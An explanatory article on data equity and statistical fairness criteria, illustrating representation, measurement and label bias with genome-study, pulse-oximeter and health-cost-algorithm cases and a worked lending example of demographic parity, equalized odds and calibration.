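# Data Equity in Computer Science: Fairness, Accountability, Transparency and Privacy as Tests of Biased Data and Models

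## Data equity and the numbers behind a fairness test

Data equity is the idea that data, and the systems people build on it, should treat people fairly. It covers whom the data includes, how the data describes them, who has access to it, and what happens to people when an organization acts on the results. It matters most when a computed score helps decide something important, such as a loan or a welfare claim. Computer scientists have turned parts of the idea into tests. A program can compute some of these tests from a table of counts, but others depend on documents, institutions and judgment.

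### Where the term comes from

The phrase "data equity" entered computer science during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments were making fast decisions from patchy data. In October 2020, *The Future of Privacy is Data Equity* (Howe, Jagadish and Stoyanovich, 2020) sorted data equity problems into four classes. The following March, *COVID-19 Brings Data Equity Challenges to the Fore* (Jagadish, Stoyanovich and Howe, 2021) gave the list its standard form, which distinguishes representation, feature, access and outcome equity. Public health researchers had been using the phrase for longer. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (Wang, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) points to a 2015 call for representative health data on minority groups.

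Representation equity means that the data include groups that past records left out or undercounted. In *The Many Facets of Data Equity*, Jagadish, Stoyanovich and Howe give the example of StreetBump, a phone app that the city of Boston released for reporting potholes. Better-off residents were more likely to own smartphones and install the app, so the map would have missed streets in poor districts. The city noticed and sent its own crews there.

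Feature equity concerns the columns of a data table, while representation equity concerns the rows. To find an inequity, an analyst needs the variables that would reveal it. Eviction records typically leave out race and gender, which makes it hard to tell whether evictions disproportionately affect one group. The categories within a column also matter. If a table puts everyone over 60 in one age band, an analyst cannot use it to distinguish a 61-year-old who works full days from a 95-year-old who no longer can.

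Access equity is about who can see and use the data. If a state does not share its COVID-19 case data, outside researchers cannot check the figures or combine them with other sources. Outcome equity is about what happens to people once a system is in use, including effects its designers did not foresee. In Boston, for example, families rejected an optimized system of bus routes because it disrupted their schedules, even though it improved resource use and equity.

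All four facets of data equity appear in lending. A lender's repayment records leave out people it has never lent to. If its files have no field for ethnicity or sex, the lender cannot compare how it treats different ethnic groups or men and women. On access, Jagadish and colleagues point out that Americans can see what their creditors have reported about them and can challenge errors. They consider this arrangement far from perfect, but think most other data-driven systems are much worse.

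### A term without an agreed definition

Jagadish and colleagues define equality as equal treatment regardless of need, and equity as treating people differently according to their endowments and needs, with the aim of equal outcomes. From this they conclude that equity is "a much richer concept than a simple mathematical criterion". Unequal access to housing, jobs and health care affects the data long before anyone trains a model, and a constraint that an engineer adds at the final step does not address the earlier ones. In the longer journal version, *The Many Facets of Data Equity* (2023), they call isolating and formalizing equity problems "inadequate in practice". They object to stopping at formulas, but they do use them. Their own research includes algorithms that repair biased databases, and they suggest mathematical privacy guarantees as a way to release sensitive statistics.

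Other researchers use the word in other ways, or use it without saying what they mean. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness*, collected 202 papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords mention equity or inequity. Only 54 of them, or 27%, defined equity explicitly. The definitions they found fall into three families:

- **Need-based:** people with greater need get more, as when a food charity sends donations to the recipients who need them most.
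- **Contribution-based:** rewards are in proportion to the work a person puts in.
- **Equality-based:** a system is equitable when it produces equal statistics across groups.

Many of the standard fairness formulas require a statistic to be equal across groups, so they are equality-based. A system can therefore pass an "equity" test of this sort and still fall short of equity as Jagadish and colleagues define it, because their definition may require unequal treatment.

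In the World Economic Forum's *Advancing Data Equity* (2024), a council of experts wrote that data equity had no clear, widely accepted definition and defined it as a "shared responsibility for fair data practices" in the service of human rights, opportunity and dignity. The council had already published this wording in the Forum's *Defining Data Equity* (2024). That earlier paper also considers whether the people who contribute data share in the value that others make from it, a concern that the original four facets do not name separately.

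To apply the definition, the council drew on Te Mana o te Raraunga, a Māori model of data sovereignty, and listed ten characteristics to examine. Two belong to the data (sensitivity and accessibility), four to the purpose (trust, value, originality and application) and four to the people involved (relationship, expertise, accountability and responsibility). Each comes with questions for an organization to ask itself, such as whether it has consulted members of the cultures its project affects. The council accurately calls this a "framework for inquiry". It contains no thresholds, so two organizations could answer every question in good faith and reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

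The most demanding definition of data equity comes from research on data justice, which treats data practices as part of a wider distribution of power. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022) defines data equity as overhauling power imbalances and forms of oppression, with privacy and algorithmic bias as only some of its concerns. On this view, better and more representative data serve equity only partially, because the first decision is whether to collect the data at all. No measurement of a finished model could establish equity in this sense. The vocabulary has not settled since. *Data Equity Principles* (2026), a comparison of more than twenty sources from Radboud University in the Netherlands, treats "data ethics", "data justice", "inclusive data" and "responsible data" as other names for the same field. The sources share similar principles but apply them differently.

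### Five criteria and their formulas

Wang and colleagues wanted a way for research teams to check their own work. They took the four facets as background and added criteria that computer scientists already used to assess AI systems: fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (often shortened to FATE), together with privacy and confidentiality. They also added five concepts from public health, including selection bias and representativeness, which concern whether a sample can support conclusions about a population. They looked for a computable quantity for each concept, with uneven results.

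Privacy has the firmest mathematical basis of the four tests. Its best-known formula, differential privacy, guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. People disagree about how small ε should be and how much the protection reduces accuracy, but ε gives them a common measure of protection.

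Fairness can be measured with many exact formulas. Each is easy to compute, but Wang and colleagues note that they are often incompatible with one another. A claim that a model is "fair" therefore means little unless the speaker specifies the formula.

Researchers' formulas for transparency measure things narrower than transparency itself. Quantitative Input Influence measures how much a quantity, such as the probability of approval, changes when a single input is scrambled at random. Another formula gives the smallest share of a model's inputs that accounts for, say, 90% of the total importance of all inputs. Both describe the model, but neither measures whether an applicant who was refused understands why, which is closer to what most people want from transparency.

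Wang and colleagues note that accountability has no universally accepted metric. Organizations instead use indicators such as how quickly they respond to incidents or how often they comply with audits. A company could score well on both even if nobody there is held responsible for a harmful decision. Measuring ethics presents much the same problem. The available "composite scores" combine indicators of fairness, accountability, openness and bias mitigation, so every dispute about those indicators also applies to the scores, along with a new one about how to weight them.

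In the January journal version of their paper, Wang, Boyd and colleagues (2026) warn that data equity is a first step and does not by itself guarantee equity in the decisions people later make.

### Notation and a lending example

The fairness formulas all start from the same few quantities. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. For each applicant:

- **X** stands for the features the lender uses, such as income and repayment history.
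- **A** is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity across which someone wants to compare treatment. Its value is a for members of group A and b for members of group B.
- **Y** is the outcome, the fact the lender is trying to predict. Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay a loan, and Y = 0 that the applicant would not.
- **S** is the score, the number that the lender's model computes for the applicant.
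- **D** is the decision. The lender sets a threshold t, grants the loan (D = 1) if S is at least t, and refuses it (D = 0) otherwise.

The label is the lender's record of whether an applicant repaid, and it can differ from the true outcome, Y. Refused applicants have no label because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. Analysts can measure such errors and gaps in the data before they train a model. In this example, the true value of Y is given for everyone, including refused applicants.

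In group A, 500 of the 1,000 applicants would repay. The lender grants loans to 400 of them and to 100 of those who would not repay. In group B, 200 would repay, and the lender grants loans to 160 of them and to 160 of the others. A confusion matrix is a table that sorts people by decision and outcome in this way.

| Group and decision | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would not repay (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
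| Group A, loan | 400 true positives | 100 false positives | 500 |
| Group A, refused | 100 false negatives | 400 true negatives | 500 |
| Group B, loan | 160 true positives | 160 false positives | 320 |
| Group B, refused | 40 false negatives | 640 true negatives | 680 |

"Positive" and "negative" refer to the decision, and "true" and "false" to whether the decision matches the outcome. A false negative is a person who would have repaid the loan but did not get it. Every rate that a fairness test uses is one of these counts, or a sum of them, divided by another count or sum.

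| Rate | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all applicants who would repay | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Selection rate | share of all applicants who get loans | 500/1,000 = 50% | 320/1,000 = 32% |
| True positive rate | share of those who would repay who get loans | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | share of those who would not repay who get loans | 100/500 = 20% | 160/800 = 20% |
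| False negative rate | share of those who would repay who are refused | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | share of those with loans who would repay | 400/500 = 80% | 160/320 = 50% |

The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have the number of true positives as the numerator. They differ in the denominator. For group B, the true positive rate is P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b), where the bar means "given". Of the 200 people who would repay, 160 got loans, so the rate is 80%. The positive predictive value is P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b). Of the 320 people who got loans, the same 160 would repay, so the value is 50%.

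The lender has identical error rates in both groups but ends up with very different loan books because the groups have different proportions of good and bad risks. In each group, it approves 80% of the good risks and 20% of the bad ones. Group A has 500 good risks and 500 bad ones, so the lender makes 400 good loans and 100 bad ones. Group B has 200 good risks and 800 bad ones, so it makes 160 good loans and 160 bad ones.

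Whether this looks fair depends largely on which measure is used. Applicants who would repay have the same 80% chance of a loan in either group, and the lender's decisions are right for 800 of the 1,000 applicants in each. But 50% of applicants in group A get loans, compared with 32% in group B. Among those who get loans, one in five defaults in group A and one in two in group B, so a loan to a member of group B is much riskier for the lender and more often leaves a default on the borrower's record. Among those refused, about 6% in group B would have repaid (40 of 680), compared with 20% in group A, which suggests that the lender is being harder on group A.

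Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, equalized odds requires equal true and false positive rates, and predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values. These criteria can conflict, and this lender satisfies only equalized odds.

The counts also don't show why 500 people in one group would repay and only 200 in the other. Lower wages caused by past discrimination could produce that gap, as could a difference in who chose to apply. Someone with a need-based idea of equity would want to know the cause before judging the lender, while someone who defines fairness as equal error rates might consider it irrelevant.

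## Bias in data before a model is trained

The lending example assumed that the true outcome was known for all 2,000 applicants. A real lender has only its records, which can omit people, omit facts about them, get a fact wrong, or supply the wrong thing to predict. An analyst can measure all four faults before training a model, but most of the measures require comparing the records with another source, such as a census or a more accurate instrument.

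### Missing people

The participation-to-prevalence ratio is the simplest measure of who is missing from a dataset. It is a group's share of the people in the dataset divided by its share of the population the dataset should represent. A ratio of 1 means exact proportion, and researchers often accept anything from 0.8 to 1.2.

Genome-wide association studies, which search many people's DNA for variants associated with a disease or trait, fall far outside that range. Wang and colleagues added up the participants in a public catalog of these studies from March 2005 to April 2025. Dividing one of their two sets of shares by the other gives the ratios below.

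| Ancestry | Share of participants | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 87.0% | 9.0% | 9.7 |
| East Asian | 5.1% | 20.0% | 0.26 |
| African | 1.1% | 15.5% | 0.07 |
| South Asian and other Asian | 0.4% | 33.8% | 0.01 |

Relative to population, people of European ancestry appear roughly 800 times as often as people in the South Asian and other Asian group. The catalog's total of 1.83 billion participants counts a person once for each study that uses their DNA, so these shares reflect how often researchers use each group's DNA, not how many different people provided it. Earlier counts also showed the imbalance, with a European share of 81% in 2016 and 86% in June 2021. Findings from such data may not hold as well for other populations, even with the best statistical methods for transferring them.

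This sort of bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so collecting more data of the same kind does not help, but changing who gets recruited does. The UK Biobank relies on volunteers, while the All of Us program in the United States recruits more people from underrepresented groups than their share of the population. This can push a small group's ratio above 1.2, which would count as a fault under the 0.8–1.2 band, although the group may need the extra members before anyone can estimate much about it.

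The ratio also depends on the choice of reference population. World population is sensible for claims about human genetics in general, but a hospital deciding whether to trust a genetic test should use its own patients. Wang and colleagues also cite an objection from Parikh and colleagues (2025) that the ratio can highlight imbalances that do not affect the result and miss kinds of people who are too rare in the data for any reliable estimate.

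One alternative is Tipton's generalizability index from 2014. The analyst estimates each person's probability q of being in the sample, given their traits, and compares how q is distributed in the sample (density f) and in the population (density g):

β = ∫ √(f(q) g(q)) dq

The index is 1 if the distributions match and 0 if they don't overlap, and a common rule of thumb is a minimum of 0.90. If the only trait is a category such as ancestry, the integral becomes a sum of √(sample share × population share) over the categories. For the genome figures, that sum is at most about 0.58.

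Coverage is a different measure that sets a minimum count for every combination of attributes. Suppose a lender has records on 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 500 are women and 200 belong to group B. Both counts are in proportion to the population, so the ratios for sex and for group are all 1. Yet the 200 borrowers from group B could be 190 men and 10 women. A coverage rule with a minimum of 50 would flag the women of group B, and the lender could then look for more data on them. The right minimum depends on the analysis.

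The number of combinations grows quickly. Five attributes with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 full combinations, or 5⁵ = 3,125 if partial ones such as "women in group B, any age" count too. Jagadish and colleagues have developed efficient ways to find the gaps, including those that appear only when someone joins several tables, and to fill several at once with new data. A search can skip some combinations, because if there are too few women in group B, there are also too few women in group B under 30.

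### Missing and coarse variables

Like eviction records, medical records in many places do not include race. Jagadish and colleagues note that this made it hard for US policymakers to explore racial differences in COVID-19 infections and deaths.

The basic measure of missing data is the share of each group's records in which a given field is blank. If the shares differ, an analyst who drops incomplete records removes a larger share of one group than another. Wang and colleagues warn that this often happens to people with limited access to health care. When the blank field is group membership, the analyst can't make this comparison.

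Some analysts fill the gap by guessing membership from other fields, such as postcode. A postcode cannot settle any one person's race, and it can mislead in the aggregate too. Several COVID-19 outbreaks were in prisons, whose racial makeup probably differs from that of the surrounding area. If some people have reported their own group, an analyst can check the guesses against those reports with Cohen's kappa:

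κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Suppose 80% of people belong to group A and a program guesses "A" for everyone. It agrees with 80% of the self-reports, but the rate expected by chance is also 80%, so κ is 0. Researchers can also test a model's fairness without group membership on file, but with somewhat less certainty.

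*Bridging genomics' greatest challenge*, a review of ancestry bias in genetics, notes that a growing proportion of genome studies list ancestry as "missing". It interprets this as a sign of greater precision, since race and ethnicity are not the same as genetic ancestry. But measures of representation then leave these participants out. Wang and colleagues excluded entries with no reported ancestry, so their 87.0% is a share of the participants whose ancestry the catalog gives.

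Categories can also be too coarse. Suppose a lender records only the continent where each applicant was born. Applicants from Asia repay 50% of the time, the same as everyone else, but this average combines a 70% rate for one nationality with a 30% rate for another of equal size. A test that uses only continent would find no difference. To measure how much outcomes vary within each broad category, the lender needs finer categories for at least a sample of applicants. A gender field with only two values has a more basic fault, because for some people neither value is correct.

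### Mismeasured inputs

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a person's blood from how the blood absorbs red and near-infrared light. It tends to read too high in patients with darker skin, so it can show a safe level when the true level, measured from arterial blood, is dangerously low. This condition is called occult hypoxemia. According to the review by Wang and colleagues, Sjoding and colleagues found in 2020 that the rate of occult hypoxemia was nearly three times as high in Black patients as in White patients. Researchers first reported the problem more than 30 years ago.

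The natural measure of measurement bias is the average of X* − X in each group, where X is the true value and X* the recorded one. Error that affects all groups alike usually weakens the patterns in the data, but error that differs by group can shift results in any direction. Consistency is a poor guide to this bias, because an oximeter that reads three points too high for the same patient every time could still have an excellent intraclass correlation coefficient, a standard measure of whether repeated readings agree.

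A measurement error of a few percentage points matters when there is a cutoff. Suppose a hospital treats patients whose reading is below 92%, and the device is accurate for one group but reads three points too high for another. If a patient from each group has a true level of 90%, the hospital will treat the first, whose reading is 90%, but not the second, whose reading is 93%. A model that takes the reading as an input will make the same mistake, even if it treats equal readings identically.

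During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals used oximeter thresholds to decide who needed care. Studies that Wang and colleagues review found that readings that overestimated blood oxygen delayed recognition that Black and Hispanic patients needed treatment. In November 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper on better ways to test the devices, including attention to patients' skin pigmentation.

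### Wrong labels: predicting cost instead of health

An error in the label does more damage than an error in one input, because the model learns to reproduce it and the tests then count it as correct. The best-known example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

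*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the program and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

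Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anemia at a given score.

The cause was the label the algorithm was trained to predict. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the label was the cost of each patient's care the following year. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, the following year's care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care cost $1,801 a year less for Black patients than for White patients. An algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would therefore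 still tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the difference in cost. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, including transport, demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

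To estimate the effect on who got help, they simulated replacing White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models that differed only in the label, and compared the 3% of patients whom each ranked highest:

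| Label | Share of all costs found | Share of active chronic conditions found | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A designer could easily have defended any of these labels, yet the choice among them nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. Even the higher share is well below the simulation's 46.5%, partly because the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, while a model has to predict them.

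Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. This difference could easily be chance (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million of its own patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. According to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, New York's insurance regulator would investigate the algorithm, which the report identifies as Optum's. After working with dozens of organizations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021)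 reported in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that biased algorithms were in use throughout the health care system. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* cites a 2025 survey across 16 states in which 84% of health insurers reported using AI or machine learning, for example to detect fraud or to decide whether to approve a treatment in advance.

The test behind these results works for any label. Let H be a better measure of what the label is supposed to stand for. The label is unbiased, as far as H can show, if people with the same score have the same average H in each group:

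E[H | S = s, A = a] = E[H | S = s, A = b]

The result depends on how well H measures health. A count of chronic conditions includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed, and people who see doctors less often get fewer diagnoses. If that was true of the Black patients in the study, the real gap in health was larger than the measured one.

### Passing every test on the wrong label

Suppose the lender in the earlier example once lent to all 2,000 applicants. In group A, 500 people repaid, and the records are correct. In group B, 200 people repaid, but the lender's system posted some payments late and recorded 50 of these people as defaulters. The label L is 1 for everyone recorded as having repaid, which is 500 people in group A and 150 in group B.

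The lender now trains a model that predicts L perfectly, and lends to exactly those 650 people. When the decisions are compared with the label, both groups have a true positive rate of 100%, a false positive rate of 0% and a positive predictive value of 100%, so the model passes every fairness test that uses the recorded outcomes. But the true positive rate based on what people really did is 100% in group A and 150/200 = 75% in group B. The lender refuses 50 good customers in group B and counts all 50 refusals as correct because it audits the model against the label.

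More test data of the same kind would not reveal the problem. The tests use only the decision D, the label L and the group A, so they can't detect that L differs from the true outcome Y more often in one group. The test for equal selection rates is a partial exception because it doesn't use labels. To find the error, the lender has to check labels against a sample of payments and calculate how often they are wrong in each group.

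Even correct labels can reflect unfair treatment. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) points out that employers who discriminate against people with disabilities make it harder for them to repay loans. A lender's record of a default can therefore be accurate even when an employer's discrimination contributed to the default.

### Records that depend on earlier decisions

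Police records illustrate another way labels go wrong. People call the police about a murder or a noisy party, but rarely about jaywalking or minor drug possession. As Jagadish and colleagues explain, officers record those offenses only when they see one and choose not to ignore it, and their choices have historically been racially biased. The number of recorded offenses therefore depends on how many occur, what fraction the police see, and what fraction of those they write down.

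If a department uses the record to decide where to send patrols, the error can compound. Suppose two districts have the same amount of minor drug crime and the same number of patrols, and every patrol sees the same number of offenses. Officers record 80% of what they see in the first district and 50% in the second. After a year, the first district has 1.6 times as many recorded offenses. The department assigns the next year's patrols in proportion to recorded offenses, and the ratio of recorded offenses rises to 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56. A year later it is about 4.1, although the two districts still have the same amount of crime.

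Even with unbiased officers, the imbalance in the records would persist. If the first district starts with twice as many patrols, it produces twice as many records and so keeps twice as many patrols. Jagadish and colleagues describe this mechanism but do not measure its effect. An analyst could measure it by estimating offenses independently of patrols, such as through an anonymous survey of residents, and then comparing the fraction recorded in each district.

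Lenders face a similar problem because refused applicants have no label. If a model underrates group B, the lender refuses more of its members and collects less of the evidence that would show the mistake. The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, accepting some losses to get their labels.

### Two assumptions about the data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that every method for making decisions fair relies on an assumption about how the data relate to the world. They distinguish between people's true qualities, the recorded versions of those qualities, and the decisions. A college might want to admit students with grit, for example, but have only a survey score for it. Since nobody can observe the true qualities, the designer has to assume how the recorded versions relate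 to them.

One assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that the records preserve real differences between people. For any two applicants, the distance between their records is within a small tolerance of the distance between their true qualities. The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that true qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group. Formally, the Wasserstein distance between the groups' distributions is close to zero. This distance is the smallest average amount by which the qualities of one group's members would have to change for their distribution to match another group's.

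Each assumption justifies a different method. If the records are accurate, a system that gives similar scores to people with similar records also gives similar scores to people who really are similar. This doesn't hold for yes-or-no decisions, because any cutoff separates some people who are almost identical. If the groups are equal, a system that gives each group similar decisions is nondiscriminatory, in the sense that it doesn't distort the differences between groups much more than the differences within them.

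A method causes harm when its assumption is wrong. If the groups really differ and a college equalizes their admission rates, some members of the better-qualified group lose places to less qualified applicants. If the records exaggerate a difference and the college trusts them, it gives the favored group more places than its members' abilities justify.

It helps to write the gap between two groups in the records as a sum:

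recorded gap = real gap + gap added by measurement

"What you see is what you get" sets the last term to zero, and "we're all equal" sets the real gap to zero. If the records show a large gap, at least one of these assumptions must be false. Both are false when biased measurement widens a difference that already exists, a possibility Friedler and colleagues acknowledge.

In the health care case, the records were inaccurate because cost understated Black patients' needs. The groups also differed in health: Black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic illnesses, compared with 1.20 for White patients. If a hospital had assumed the groups were equally healthy and selected the same fraction of each, Black patients would have made up 11.9% of those automatically identified for the program, in line with their share of the sample. They made up 17.7% under the biased algorithm, so this seemingly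 fair rule would have left them worse off.

Detecting bias in a dataset usually requires evidence from outside it. Arterial blood tests revealed the bias in oximeters because they measure blood oxygen more accurately. Diagnoses and lab results similarly revealed the bias in the cost label. Where no better measurement exists, an experiment can help. For example, a lender could make loans to a random sample of the group B applicants it would otherwise refuse. If they repay more often than its model predicted, the model was underrating them.

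Evidence is weaker for qualities such as academic potential. Friedler and colleagues cite research in which verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, functioned differently for African-American students. That is a reason to doubt those questions. But comparing some questions with others can't reveal a bias that all the questions share, and there is no direct measure of potential to check the scores against.

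"We're all equal" has a second meaning that no measurement could refute. It can mean that a decision should treat groups as equal even if they differ today, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of a neighborhood school. The mathematics is the same under either meaning. In the original lending example, even if an investigation established that past wage discrimination explains the whole gap in repayment, the lender would still have to decide whether to hold that gap against today's applicants and, if not, who should bear the cost of the extra defaults.

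## Group fairness: three statistical criteria

Group fairness criteria compare how a system treats different groups of people. Researchers have proposed dozens of them, but *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, argues that there are essentially three. Below, S ⊥ A means that the score S and the protected attribute A are statistically independent, so a person's group gives no information about their score.

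- **Independence** (S ⊥ A): scores have the same distribution in every group.
- **Separation** (S ⊥ A | Y): scores have the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome.
- **Sufficiency** (Y ⊥ A | S): people with the same score have the same rate of positive outcomes in every group.

Replacing the score S with the decision D gives the version of each criterion for decisions. The two versions can give different results, because a lender's decisions may satisfy a criterion at one threshold and violate it at another. Suppose the model in the lending example produces only four scores:

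| Score | Group A: applicants | Of whom would repay | Group B: applicants | Of whom would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 500 | 400 | 80 | 64 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 240 | 96 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 200 | 40 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 480 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.4 reproduces the original example, with 500 loans in group A and 320 in group B. Raising the threshold to 0.5 changes nothing for group A, but 240 fewer people in group B get loans. The table below gives the rates at each threshold, with group A first.

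| Criterion for decisions | Rate that must be equal | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | selection rate | 50%, 32% | 50%, 8% |
| Equal opportunity | true positive rate | 80%, 80% | 80%, 32% |
| Predictive equality | false positive rate | 20%, 20% | 20%, 2% |
| Predictive parity | positive predictive value | 80%, 50% | 80%, 80% |

### Independence

For decisions, independence is the same as demographic parity, also known as statistical parity:

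P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

The lender violates it at both thresholds.

Conditional demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups only among people who share a characteristic W, such as an income band. Suppose the lender, using the 0.4 threshold, approves in each group 60% of high-income applicants and 20% of low-income applicants. If 750 of the 1,000 applicants in group A have high incomes and 300 of the 1,000 in group B do, the overall selection rates are still 50% and 32%, but conditional demographic parity holds.

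A bad choice of W can hide discrimination. In 1955 the Duke Power Company in the United States began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which drastically limited the number of eligible Black employees. The Supreme Court later found that the requirement had little to do with job performance. An auditor who compared only employees with diplomas could have found equal promotion rates and missed the problem.

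*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes two objections to demographic parity, both traced to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. One is that a lender can satisfy it by choosing carelessly in one group. Suppose the lender keeps its decisions for group A and gives loans to 500 randomly chosen members of group B. Both selection rates are now 50%. But 400 borrowers in group A will repay, compared with only about 100 in group B, where the other 400 or so will have a default on their records. *Classification* points out that group B then acquires a bad track record, which could count against its members later. A lender could do this without malice if it had too little data on group B to tell good risks from bad.

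The other objection is that a perfect predictor violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ, though whether that is a flaw in the criterion is a moral question. A lender that knew who would repay would make 500 loans in group A and 200 in group B. Its selection rates of 50% and 20% would be further apart than those of the original lender, which makes mistakes. To equalize them at 35%, it would have to refuse 150 people in group A who would repay and lend to 150 in group B who would not.

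### Separation

Hardt and colleagues proposed a criterion that a perfect predictor always satisfies. Equalized odds, the version of separation for decisions, requires equal selection rates among people with the same outcome:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

The condition for y = 1 is equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as a separate, weaker criterion. Under it, people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. The condition for y = 0 is predictive equality, or equal false positive rates. At a threshold of 0.4, the lender satisfies both. The lottery for group B fails equal opportunity because it gives loans to only about half of the members who would repay, compared with 80% in group A.

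The lender's scores do not satisfy separation, even though its decisions do. Among people who would repay, the average score is 0.68 in group A and 0.49 in group B. If the scores satisfied separation, any threshold applied to both groups would give equalized odds. Here, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts the true positive rate in group B from 80% to 32%.

These names can be confusing because some analysts count default as the positive outcome. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026), a study of credit default prediction, uses "equal opportunity" to compare how well a model identifies people who default across groups. In this section's notation, where Y = 1 means repayment, that is predictive equality. A claim that a lender satisfies "equal opportunity" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which outcome is positive.

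Separation relies on accurate labels. Label errors let the earlier lender with late-posted payments pass its tests, but they can also make a lender fail a test it should pass. Suppose the data wrongly label 50 of the 200 people in group B who would repay as defaulters, and that 40 of those 50 got loans. According to the labels, 150 people in group B would repay and 120 of them got loans, so the true positive rate is still 80%. But 850 people are now labeled as defaulters and 200 of them got loans, so the false positive rate is 23.5%, compared with 20% in group A. An auditor would conclude that the lender was too lenient with group B, and the lender might respond by refusing more people in that group.

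Hiring data can mislead too. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to give groups equal base rates. Traditional measures then appeared to show parity, but data from an audit study still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%. *Classification* accepts that separation is useless when the target variable is bad, but argues that any model trained to predict that variable is useless too. It suggests that if people cannot agree on an adequate target, they may need to stop using supervised learning for that decision.

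Even with correct labels, error rates depend on who is in the group. If 200 more people with a score of 0 apply from group B and the lender refuses them all, the group's false positive rate falls from 20% to 16% (160 of 1,000), although nothing has changed for anyone else. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice. If prosecutors began charging more Black people with minor drug crimes, and judges released these low-risk defendants before trial, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall, and the system would look fairer to them even though the policy arguably harmed Black people.

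### Sufficiency and calibration

For decisions, sufficiency requires people who received the same decision to have the same rate of positive outcomes in every group. Predictive parity is the part of this that concerns people who were selected:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

The lender fails this test at a threshold of 0.4.

For scores, calibration within groups is slightly stricter than sufficiency. The repayment rate at each score has to be the same in every group, and it also has to equal the score:

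P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and group a

The four scores in the example satisfy this. If the lender multiplied them all by ten, they would satisfy sufficiency but not calibration, since 80% of people with a score of 8 would repay. *Classification* shows that replacing each score with the repayment rate of the people who received it always turns a sufficient score into a calibrated one. Some authors use "calibration" for both criteria. Under the looser meaning, scores need not equal the actual risks. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that subtracting every true risk from 1 gives a score that meets the looser criterion, although anyone who read it as a risk would rank people in reverse order.

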